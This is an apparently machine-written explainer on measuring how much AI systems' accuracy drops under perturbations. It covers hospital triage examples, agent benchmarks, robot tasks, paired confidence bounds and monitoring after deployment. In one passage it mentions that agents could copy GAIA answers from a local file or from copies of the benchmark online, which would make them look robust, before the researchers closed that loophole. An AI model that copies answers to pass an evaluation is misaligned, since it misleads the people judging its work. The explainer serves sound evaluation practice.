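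A loss of accuracy can fall mainly on one group. Suppose that half of a hospital's 2,000 test patients are women and that its AI system is right on 90% of the cases in each group. After the hospital adds typos, the system is right on 84% of the women's cases and 88% of the men's. Overall accuracy is 86%, so the loss of 4 points is within a tolerance of 5 points, but accuracy for women has fallen by 6 points. The hospital should apply the tolerance to each group separately.

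Overall accuracy can also hide added errors, because gains cancel losses. If a casual tone makes the system miss 40 more urgent patients but raise 40 fewer false alarms, its accuracy stays the same. The hospital should therefore count missed urgent patients and false alarms separately.

Patients also put their expectations into their questions. Somebody who writes "This treatment works, right?" has given no evidence that it does, so the medical content of the answer should be the same as for a neutral question. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines how sensitive language models are to such framing. A tester should compare the facts in the two answers rather than their wording, which may differ because a good doctor might well respond to the patient's hopes.

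For other kinds of text, *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites two results. In one, single-character typos lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, on school mathematics from 43.7% to 38.6%. In the other, Bogavelli and colleagues tested models on business tasks and found that changes in prompt format, word order or language could lower performance by up to 40 percentage points. Smaller models were sometimes more consistent than larger ones. The 40-point figure is the largest drop across very different kinds of change. A model may do worse in another language because it is less proficient in that language, which is a different problem from sensitivity to layout.

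### Changed names, changed numbers and extra details

The best-known early test of this kind on mathematics is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). It creates new versions of the school word problems in GSM8K by changing details such as names and numbers while keeping the structure of the solution. Models that could solve the original problems failed on some of the new versions. Aravindan and Kejriwal take this as a sign that the models relied on spurious correlations instead of understanding how the parts of a problem relate.

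When a test changes the numbers in a word problem, a model's accuracy may fall because the arithmetic is harder. Changing the name "Sophie" to "Olga" doesn't affect the difficulty, but replacing 7 × 8 with 67 × 89 does, and people would make more mistakes too. A tester can check for this by giving the model the same calculations without the story. If it gets those wrong as often, its trouble is with arithmetic.

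The original problems may also have been in the training data. If the model memorized some of the answers, its score on those problems is inflated, and its accuracy on the new versions is a better estimate of what it can do. The drop in accuracy would then be mostly a correction of the original score, and wouldn't show that changing a name confuses the model.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. School problems no longer challenge the leading models, and in *The Illusion of Robustness* irrelevant context hardly changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. (Distractors that somebody has searched for deliberately are another matter, as the mathematics problems with misleading hints showed.)

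### Reworded requests and faulty tools

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of context changes, which concerns AI agents. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The paper used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

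The protocol prescribes five runs of each task in the clean condition. It then changes one of three things:

- For rewording, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- For tool faults, the test software disturbed each call to a tool with a probability of 0.2. Most of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures.
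- For format changes, the software altered names and data formats. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", for instance, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

Each score is the accuracy after the change divided by the clean accuracy, capped at 1. The cap removes chance gains but not chance losses, so the average score would be slightly below 1 even if the changes had no effect.

Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy under tool faults and format changes. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows that on GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy under tool faults, and all of them kept at least 91% under format changes. Rewording reduced accuracy more. Agents kept between 66% and 100%, and eight kept 82% or less. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle genuine technical failures better than rephrased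 requests.

Part of the explanation is that the fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the software retries a disturbed call itself, up to three times, before it returns an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail with a probability of

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

and only 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls end in an error that the agent has to deal with. If a task takes ten calls, there is an 81% chance that the agent never sees an error. Far more calls went wrong in Gupta's test. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a seriously unreliable tool.

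GPT-5.2 was the only agent that did badly under faults on GAIA. It kept only 62% of its accuracy, a loss of about 13 points. It lost no accuracy on τ-bench. An error in one call out of 48 hardly seems enough to cause the loss on GAIA, so something may have gone wrong in the test run.

The format changes were also limited. When the agent used a renamed field, the software translated the name back, so the agent only had to use the names it was shown. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the suite leaves out larger disruptions, such as a restructured database or a new version of an interface.

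### How much the agents lost

The table shows the results under rewording for seven of the models. It combines Princeton's pages on GAIA, Google's models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Each loss in points is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share lost, rounded to a whole number.

| Model and release date | GAIA: clean accuracy (%) | Share kept | Loss (points) | τ-bench: clean accuracy (%) | Share kept | Loss (points) |
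|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 12.9 | 0.66 | 4 | 20.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5 | 0.82 | 9 | 71.8 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7 | 0.69 | 14 | 59.0 | 0.83 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 33.2 | 0.73 | 9 | 60.3 | 0.87 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2 | 0.86 | 11 | 82.1 | 0.84 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8 | 0.91 | 6 | 79.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
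| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2 | 0.88 | 10 | 80.8 | 0.92 | 6 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, Claude 3 Haiku is the only model in the table that passes on GAIA, even though it is the weakest and lost the largest share of its accuracy. It passes because its original accuracy was so low that losing a third of it amounted to no more than 5 points.

Newer models kept a larger share of their accuracy than their predecessors on both benchmarks: GPT-5.5 compared with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash with 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly more points on GAIA than 2.5 Pro did, because its initial accuracy was much higher.

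Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA because only a few sequences of actions make sense on τ-bench, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error grows in later steps. The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 fit this explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro kept slightly less of their accuracy on τ-bench than on GAIA.

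They found no systematic link between robustness and task difficulty. They also report that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Overall reliability is an average that includes how consistently agents behave and how well they predict their own success.

Small differences on τ-bench deserve little weight, because one of 26 tasks counts for almost 4 points. The published clean accuracies also fit three runs per task better than five. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. Under format changes, GPT-5.5 kept 91.9% of this accuracy, which works out to 73.1%, or 19 of 26 tasks. The loss is 6.4 points, so it fails with a tolerance of 5 points. If it had solved one more task, it would have lost only 2.6 points and passed.

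An agent's results also vary when nothing has changed. GPT-5.5's published consistency score implies that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on five of the 26 tasks in the clean condition. If it ran all the tasks again, its accuracy would typically move by about 4 points. Testers therefore need to repeat the clean condition as a control, or they will mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new format. The measured loss can also differ between task sets. Under tool faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 78% of its accuracy on the 26 tasks and all of it on the original 50.

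### Whether the paraphrases kept the task the same

The published examples of paraphrases show how easily the task changes. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so it has already done most of the reasoning for the agent. In another example, a customer with "3 checked bags" becomes one with "a few bags with me", three in total. An airline agent could reasonably wonder whether to charge for them. (The bags come from a stronger level of rewording than the one behind the main results.)

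The software removed leftover formatting and discarded paraphrases shorter than ten characters, but neither step checked whether the meaning stayed the same. Some of the measured loss in performance could therefore come from paraphrases that dropped information, and paraphrases that made the task easier could hide some real loss. A blind check by people, like the one for altered patient records, would catch paraphrases that change the right answer.

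The agents also have to solve the task in the intended way. Before the final version of the study, some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on their own system or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. An agent that copies an answer depends little on the question's wording, so it would look robust for the wrong reason. Rabanser and colleagues closed these loopholes and published new results.

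These agents all predate the second half of 2026. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, an article by Toloka, a company that evaluates AI systems, covers a later model, but it examines a change of model rather than a change of context. Two versions of GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents, but every GPT-5.6 configuration did worse than its GPT-5.5 counterpart on the same 711 business workflows. Where GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures involved unnecessary actions or a wrong value written to a record. A hospital that has tested one version of a system should repeat the test before it installs the next.

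### Wrong results and planted errors

When a tool returns a plausible but wrong value instead of an error message, the agent gets no warning of the problem. A summary of the benchmark PlanBench-XL on the website Live in the Future reports that these silent failures led to the lowest accuracy for every model tested. Agents reused corrupted values in later calls 12.0% of the time after silent failures and 9.7% of the time after explicit errors.

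The benchmark also blocks some routes to a solution. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% with nothing blocked to about 30% with standard blocking, and to about 10% when only the longest route remained. A route to the goal remained in each case, as the comparison requires. But a longer route gives the agent more opportunities for mistakes, so some of the loss would occur even if it recognised every blocked route immediately.

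Aravindan and Kejriwal studied how models handle errors in work they receive from elsewhere. They gave 13 models, ranging from the small Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first few steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. Each model received both the correct steps and an altered version, for 100 problems per type of alteration. The question and its correct answer stayed the same, so the difference in results measures the effect of the altered steps.

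| Alteration | Example | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 9 × 4 = 15 | 50–60% for small models, much less for large ones |
| Changed unit | A time in minutes becomes seconds | More than 5% even for mid-sized models |
| False claim by the problem's author | "The problem author thinks" a wrong equation is right | About 10% for small models, slightly less for larger ones |
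| Missing steps | The model has to give the answer directly | About 10% for small models, slightly less for larger ones |
| Unnecessary steps | Remarks about birth years in a problem about ages | 0–6% |

The results are clearest for the calculation errors. A small model tends to continue from 15 as if it were correct, while a large one more often corrects it to 36, the product of 9 and 4. The unit changes introduce no error and instead test whether the model keeps track of the unit. In one example, a runner's total of 240 minutes appears as 14,400 seconds, so the model has to divide by 3,600 instead of 60 to get the hours.

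The small loss from unnecessary steps is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. In the published example, the padded solution still includes the final line, which gives Rachel's age as 19, so the model only has to repeat it. Each alteration was also tested on 100 problems, so a loss of 5 points means five fewer correct answers.

For the hospital, this matters if one AI system summarises the letters and another decides which patients are urgent. Testing the second system only on correct summaries wouldn't show whether it notices a wrong one. The hospital could plant errors in some summaries and leave the original letters in the record, so that the right decision can still be found.

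### Robots whose surroundings change

A context can also change while a system is acting. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests this on simulated robot arms that follow instructions such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. It extends LIBERO, a widely used set of such tasks on which many systems now score close to 100%. The new benchmark has 22 static changes, made before the robot starts, and 20 runtime changes, made during the task. Examples include a moved object, a different camera position, a blocked path and a delay in carrying out movements.

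The tasks have to remain possible after each change. All the researchers took part in six rounds of review, watching recordings of a robot attempting every altered task and correcting or removing the ones that no longer made sense. This left 1,648 altered tasks. They reserved the 335 that came from eight of the original tasks for evaluation, and tested 17 policies, the models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for five of the policies.

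| Policy | No change | Static changes | Runtime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |

Across the 17 policies, the average loss was 32.1 points under static changes and 26.5 under runtime changes. No policy would pass even with a tolerance of 15 points. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points without changes but did worse under both kinds of change, so a high score on the standard test is a poor basis for choosing a robust policy.

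The two lists contain different changes, so these averages don't show that runtime changes are easier. Where the same change appears in both lists, the effect of timing varies, so testers interested in both timings need to test each one. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the place for putting the object down had moved before the start, and in 29.2% when it moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the change came before the start and in 60.8% when it came during the task, perhaps because the robot had already seen enough by the time the camera moved.

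The averages also don't show that some policies failed almost completely under particular changes. Under one static change to how movements are carried out, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of attempts or fewer. X-VLA reached 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%, so the task was possible and the loss was avoidable. Training on altered tasks from an earlier benchmark didn't help much. Under static changes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with this training averaged 59.2%, and a similar version without it averaged 59.3%.

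Rewording the instruction did the least harm, and most policies lost only a few points. In some examples, however, robots made nearly the same movements when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text, and still reached for the usual spot when the object was gone. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* notes that these examples don't prove the robots had memorised the tasks. But a robot that ignores its instructions will pass any test of rewording, so testers should also include instructions for a different task and check that the robot follows them.

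## Measuring the loss and testing it against the tolerance

After testing one perturbation, such as duplicated referral letters, the hospital has two decisions from the system for each of its 2,000 test cases, one on the original record and one on the altered record. Suppose the system is right on 90% of the original records and 86% of the altered ones. Before comparing this result with the tolerance of 5 points, the hospital has to choose a measure of the loss and work out how much of the loss could be due to chance.

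### One result, several losses

The fall in accuracy from 90% to 86% is a loss of 4 percentage points. The system kept 86 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.956 of its accuracy, a ratio that Ben Braiek and Khomh list as the "robustness score". It also made 280 errors instead of 200, an increase of 40%. Which system is the least robust can depend on which of these measures is used, as three hypothetical systems show.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the perturbation | Loss (points) | Share of accuracy kept | Increase in errors |
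|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | 90% | 86% | 4 | 0.956 | 40% |
| A stronger one | 98% | 95% | 3 | 0.969 | 150% |
| A weaker one | 60% | 57% | 3 | 0.950 | 7.5% |

The hospital's system loses the most points, the weaker one keeps the smallest share of its accuracy, and the stronger one has the largest increase in errors.

Percentage points suit the hospital's tolerance because 4 points always means 40 more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. For a system that hardly ever errs, the increase in errors is more informative: a fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than a point, but errors become ten times as common. (Some measures also need other systems for comparison. ImageNet-C's score divides by AlexNet's errors, and "effective robustness" compares accuracy under a shift with what is usual for systems of the same clean accuracy.)

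Because gains cancel losses in this figure, the hospital should also count the decisions that changed. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, distinguish harmful flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, from corrections, where a wrong answer becomes right. A classifier can also replace one wrong answer with another. As shares of all cases,

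loss of accuracy = harmful flips − corrections

changed decisions = harmful flips + corrections + changed errors

Suppose that duplicated letters turn 130 of the hospital's right decisions wrong and 50 of its wrong decisions right. The loss is 80 ÷ 2,000 = 4 points, but 180 decisions, or 9%, have changed. (A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in only one way, so there are no changed errors.)

Some harm doesn't show up in either accuracy or decisions. Wei and colleagues describe images that a classifier still gets right, but with confidence that has fallen too low for the answer to be accepted. In a hospital, such cases would go to a clinician, which would add to clinicians' workload.

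A small number of changed decisions is also weak evidence of quality, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer changes none. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) did find that accurate models changed their answers much less often than inaccurate ones on multiple-choice tests with reordered options.

When a system makes a long series of decisions, the right choice at each step may not be known. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested one such system, an agent that prevents overloads in a small simulated power grid. They altered the measurements the agent received, but not the grid itself, and counted how often it chose a different action than it would have with the unaltered measurements. They also scored how similar the two actions were, added up the agent's reward, and recorded how long the grid survived. A run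 could last up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks.

Random faults in the measurements changed between 6 and 34 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, depending on how often the faults occurred. The agent's reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of their normal levels. The researchers then trained an adversary by trial and error to choose when and how to alter the measurements. It changed 53 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, and both reward and survival time fell below 30% of normal.

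The number of changed actions is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Similarity to the original actions is also a poor measure, because the actions changed by random faults differed more from the originals than those changed by the adversary. The damage seems to depend on which decisions change and when. Total reward is an incomplete measure too, because under random faults the agent took more actions to earn a similar reward, and unnecessary actions on a real grid cost money.

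An average over random faults would have made this agent look robust, so the hospital should report the largest loss for any perturbation, and for any group of patients, alongside the average. Tjhay and colleagues set no limits for their measures and leave the task of agreeing on limits with grid operators to future work.

### Why a weak system can look stable

A system with a low starting score can't lose many points, which is why Claude 3 Haiku stayed within 5 points on GAIA. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem in models that predict how road users will move, which self-driving cars depend on. The researchers sorted about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in three ways, each time keeping one kind out of training: scenes with many irrelevant road users, risky scenes, or scenes with unusual road layouts.

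A naive model trained for comparison used only the car's own past movement, without the map or other traffic. On risky scenes, its error in predicting the final position rose by only 3%, from 10.96 to 11.29 metres. The error of AutoBot, a proper prediction model, rose by 21%, from 2.76 to 3.35 metres. Judged by relative change, the naive model is far more robust, but its error is still more than three times AutoBot's.

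Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. Both are built from ratios of errors:

quality ratio = error of the naive model ÷ error of the model

stability ratio = error of the same model without the shift ÷ error of the model

"Without the shift" means the researchers trained and tested the model on scenes divided at random. They calculated each ratio once on the familiar kind of scene and once on the unfamiliar kind, multiplied the two ratios and took the square root. Then they averaged the results over five measures of error. A score above 1 means the model did better than its reference. The table shows the average scores over all three shifts, calculated from the published scores.

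| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model ranks last in quality and first in stability. Navarro and colleagues note that the two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other, although the formulas don't require this.

The stability score can hide a loss because it includes familiar scenes. Wayformer's score of 1.03 on the risky-scenes benchmark suggests no loss, even though its error in the final position was 11% higher on risky scenes than on familiar ones. The score is above 1 because Wayformer did better on familiar scenes than it had without the shift, which made up for the loss. The score also depends on how difficult the scenes are. The naive model scores 1.19 on unusual road layouts, many of which were long straight roads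 where a car's path is easy to predict.

A model can have a high quality score and still do badly on a single measure. Wayformer had the highest score, but in 6.6% of risky scenes it predicted a path that came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. The naive model did so in 5.3% and AutoBot in 3.2%. The score also depends on the reference model, and Navarro and colleagues admit that choosing one is hard.

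A system that gives every patient the same answer is right for 70% of them, which gives the hospital a simple baseline. The hospital's own system beats that baseline by 20 points on clean records and by 16 on records with duplicated letters, so it loses 4 points. Another system that fell from 72% to 71% would lose only 1 point, but it would be nearly useless because it barely beats the baseline.

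### A paired test

The measured loss of 4 points comes from 2,000 cases, and another 2,000 would have given a slightly different figure. Because the hospital tested the same cases twice, it can calculate the uncertainty from the cases that changed. Give each case a score of 1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the average score. With b harmful flips, c corrections and n cases,

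Δ = (b − c) ÷ n = (130 − 50) ÷ 2,000 = 4.0 points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n = √176.8 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.66 points

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured loss and the true one. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

4.0 + 1.645 × 0.66 ≈ 5.1 points

An upper bound calculated this way lies above the true loss in about 95% of such tests. Here it is just over 5 points, so the hospital has not shown that the loss is within the tolerance. The corresponding lower bound is 2.9 points, so the hospital has not shown that the loss exceeds the tolerance either, and the result is undecided.

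With 4,000 cases and the same rates of change, the standard error would be 0.47 points and the upper bound about 4.8, so the system would pass.

Pairing makes the test much more precise. If the hospital had measured 90% on one set of 2,000 patients and 86% on another, the standard error would have been 1.03 points and the upper bound 5.7 points. The hospital would have needed more than twice as many cases in each set to match the paired test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this gain a "free" reduction in variance and explains that the difference between two sets of scores varies less when both tend to be high or low on the same questions.

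The formula treats the cases as independent. Suppose that the 2,000 altered records are 400 patients' records, each reworded in five ways. If the five versions always succeed or fail together, the hospital has only 400 independent results, and the standard error is √5 times as large, or about 1.5 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions. The hospital would similarly draw 400 patients at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and take all five versions of each. It would then recalculate the loss and repeat the process a few thousand times. The upper bound is the value that 95% of the recalculated losses fall below. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, which suggests that many testers neglect such problems.

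(The formula also breaks down when very few cases change. If none do, it gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. A good approximation to the upper bound on the share of harmful flips is then 3 ÷ n, or 0.15% for 2,000 cases.)

### The burden of proof

Testers often check instead whether performance dropped significantly. The standard tool for paired cases is McNemar's test. If a perturbation did no net harm, each changed decision would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The chance of a split as uneven as 130 to 50 would then be far below one in a million, so the hospital's drop is highly significant. This shows that duplicated letters do some harm, which nobody doubted. The hospital wants to know whether the harm is more than 5 points, and McNemar's test doesn't address that.

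A test that requires only "no significant drop" is easier to pass with a small sample. Suppose a supplier tests 100 cases, of which 8 become wrong and 2 become right. The loss is 6 points, which exceeds the tolerance of 5. But a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 11% of the time, so the drop is not statistically significant and the supplier passes. The supplier would fail if the upper confidence bound on the loss had to be below 5 points, because that bound is about 11.

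Large samples cause the opposite problem. If 4,650 of 100,000 cases become wrong and 4,350 become right, the loss of 0.3 points is statistically significant, and a system with a harmless loss fails the test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that, with its more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would show up as a difference from chance.

The hospital's test is what medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. It assumes that the new treatment is unacceptably worse than the old one unless the data show otherwise. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies this approach to prediction models. The burden of proof is then on whoever wants to use the system, and a small or noisy test makes that burden harder to meet.

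The hospital has to set the confidence level before testing, along with its tolerance of 5 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), for example, sets a margin of 2 points in advance for its comparisons of accuracy. It also uses a stricter confidence level, with only a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a system whose loss is exactly at the limit. At that level, the hospital's upper bound on the loss is 5.3 points with 2,000 cases, so the system fails, and 4.9 with 4,000, so it passes.

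Readers who prefer another tolerance can still use the result if the hospital publishes the upper bound on the loss. That bound is 5.1 points, so a reader who accepts a tolerance of 6 can count the system as having passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* likewise reports the tightest margin that its data support.

Even good systems can fail a strict test. If a system's true loss is 4 points and 9% of its decisions change, it has only a 44% chance of passing with 2,000 test cases. The chance rises to 68% with 4,000 cases and 80% with about 5,500. A system with a true loss of only 2 points would almost certainly pass with 2,000.

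Small groups of patients are the hardest to test. Suppose a group has 100 patients, of whom 5 get a worse decision and 4 get a better one. The measured loss is 1 percentage point, but its upper bound is 5.9. The hospital can collect more cases from this group or report the result as undecided, but it shouldn't treat the group as having passed.

It also cannot keep adding cases and stop at the first pass, because every check of the results is another chance to pass by luck. If it planned from the start to check the results at 2,000 and 4,000 cases, it could split the 5% risk of a wrong pass between the two checks. The upper bound at 4,000 cases would then be 4.9, which is still a pass.

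### Variation between identical runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which adds another source of chance. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small model several times on 3,380 questions, with the model set to always pick the most probable next piece of text. After a restart, a quarter of the texts still differed, and 1.38% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Sending the questions in a different order changed 1.72%.

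The cause is rounding. The software processes many requests at once, and how it groups them affects the last digits of its calculations. That can change a single word, which then changes the rest of the answer. In one mathematics problem, Rane switched on a time-saving feature that should have had no effect on the answer. The model inserted one extra word when restating the problem, and its answer changed from the correct 26 to 13.

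Another setting, which stores the model's working memory of a text (the KV cache) at lower precision, changed 3.36% of graded answers. That is about twice as many as reordering the questions changed, so the effect was more than noise. Compared with one of the reference runs, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, so accuracy stayed almost the same and the setting would have passed a test of accuracy alone.

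Rane's proposed rule takes the share of answers that change under the new setting and subtracts the share that change between identical runs. The setting passes if the upper bound on the difference is at most 0.5 points and fails if the lower bound is above 0.5. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In one check, the rule failed a setting that was identical to the reference, because Rane had estimated the noise from a single pair of runs. That pair differed on only 25 answers, while other pairs of identical runs differed on as many as 62. Rane therefore recommends at least three reference runs.

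It is better to remove the noise where the software allows it. With calculations that don't depend on how requests are grouped, every rerun produced exactly the same texts, but speed fell by about 4%. The low-precision setting still changed 3.91% of graded answers, and all of those changes came from the setting itself.

Agents vary much more, since one different step can lead to a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve agent set-ups ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

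If a hospital ran such an agent once on clean tasks and once on perturbed ones, it could measure a loss of 3 points even if the agent's true performance had not changed. Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results. By the usual sample-size formula, the hospital would then need 9 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 2 points, and 36 runs in each for a loss of 1 point.

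Repeating runs reduces only part of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise that comes from which questions the test happens to contain. If the hospital runs every case k times in each condition,

standard error = √[(V_cases + V_runs ÷ k) ÷ n]

where V_cases is the variance due to differences between cases and V_runs the variance due to randomness in the answers. The paper finds that randomness in the answers is usually the larger part. Suppose that it makes up two thirds of the variance in the hospital's test. With five runs per case and the same measured loss, the upper bound falls from 5.1 to 4.7 points and the system passes. That is slightly better than doubling the number of cases, and it needs no new labels. A system that always gives the same answer would gain nothing.

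### Many perturbations at once

The hospital's suite contains 14 perturbations, and the system has to withstand all of them. Because it must pass every test, the overall verdict doesn't need the stricter threshold per test that statisticians normally use to limit false findings when running many tests. If the system really loses more than 5 points under one of the perturbations, it can pass overall only by passing that test, and the chance of this is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses the same "intersection-union" reasoning to combine two tests that must both succeed, so the weaker result determines the outcome.

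Adding tests makes a good system less likely to pass them all. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of 14 independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. A larger suite therefore needs more cases per perturbation, or the hospital will often get undecided results for systems that are good enough.

The hospital does need to correct for multiple tests if it wants to make claims about individual perturbations, such as "the system withstands missing weights and duplicated letters, though not the other twelve". If the true loss were just over the limit under all 14, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 51%. Holm's method limits that chance to 5%. For each perturbation, the hospital calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if the true loss were exactly 5 points. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 14, the next with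 0.05 ÷ 13, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. *A General Capacity Frontier of Complex Networks* (2026) applies this correction to several families of tests, including tests of stability under perturbation.

The largest of many measured losses is also likely to be an overestimate. Suppose that the true loss is 3 points under all 14 perturbations and that each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.66. The largest measured loss will then be about 4.1 on average. The hospital can repeat the worst perturbation on new cases to get a fair estimate. (Testing several groups of patients raises the same problems, since 14 perturbations and two groups make 28 tests.)

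### Monitoring after deployment

Conditions can change once the system is in use in ways that the suite didn't include, so the hospital should keep measuring. However, Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls repeating an ordinary test every week a "fundamental trap". The repeated tests will eventually raise a false alarm even when nothing has changed. If each weekly test uses new patients and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within a year is 93%.

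Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that people can check as often as they like. It compares two risks, which for the hospital are simply error rates. R_S is the risk on the source, meaning the data on which the hospital validated the system, and R_T is the risk on current patients. The hypotheses are

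H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

Neither risk is known exactly. The test therefore calculates an upper bound U_S on the source risk once, and updates a lower bound L_t on the current risk after each new labelled case t. It raises an alarm as soon as

L_t > U_S + ε

The lower bound L_t comes from a confidence sequence, so it has a high probability of being correct at all times simultaneously, whereas an ordinary lower bound is reliable only at one sample size chosen in advance. If the shift is within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if the upper bound U_S is too low or L_t is too high at some point. If the chance of the first error is at most 2.5%, and the chance of the second over the system's whole life is also at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

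One way to construct such a bound is to imagine betting on the system's errors. Suppose the hospital wants to refute the claim that the error rate is at most 15%. It starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies its money by 1.68 after every wrong decision and by 0.88 after every right one. If the error rate is exactly 15%, the bet is fair, because 0.15 × 1.68 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 1. If it is lower, the hospital loses money on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of *ever* reaching £20 to 1 in 20. If the true error rate is 25%, the money typically grows by about 3.4% per patient and reaches £20 after about 90 patients. The lower bound L_t is the smallest error rate that such bets have not yet refuted.

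Podkopaev and Ramdas compared a betting bound with an ordinary one in a simulation with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. Both stayed within that limit when checked once at a fixed sample size. Under continuous checking, the false-alarm rate of the ordinary bound soon exceeded 10%, while that of the betting bound did not. Splitting the permitted error across many ordinary tests also prevents excess false alarms, but it made the bounds looser and would delay real alarms.

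They then tested image classifiers on distorted pictures. With a tolerance of 10 points, a classifier of handwritten digits stayed within the limit on clean images. The only distortion that was consistently harmful was shifting the digits across the image, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. In another experiment, a system gave a set of possible labels for each picture, and the tolerance was a 5-point fall in how often the set contained the right label. Only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Detectors that look for any change in the data don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. One such detector responded in much the same way to a harmless slow drift and a harmful one. This kind of detector could have misled the hospitals whose sepsis alerts multiplied during COVID-19.

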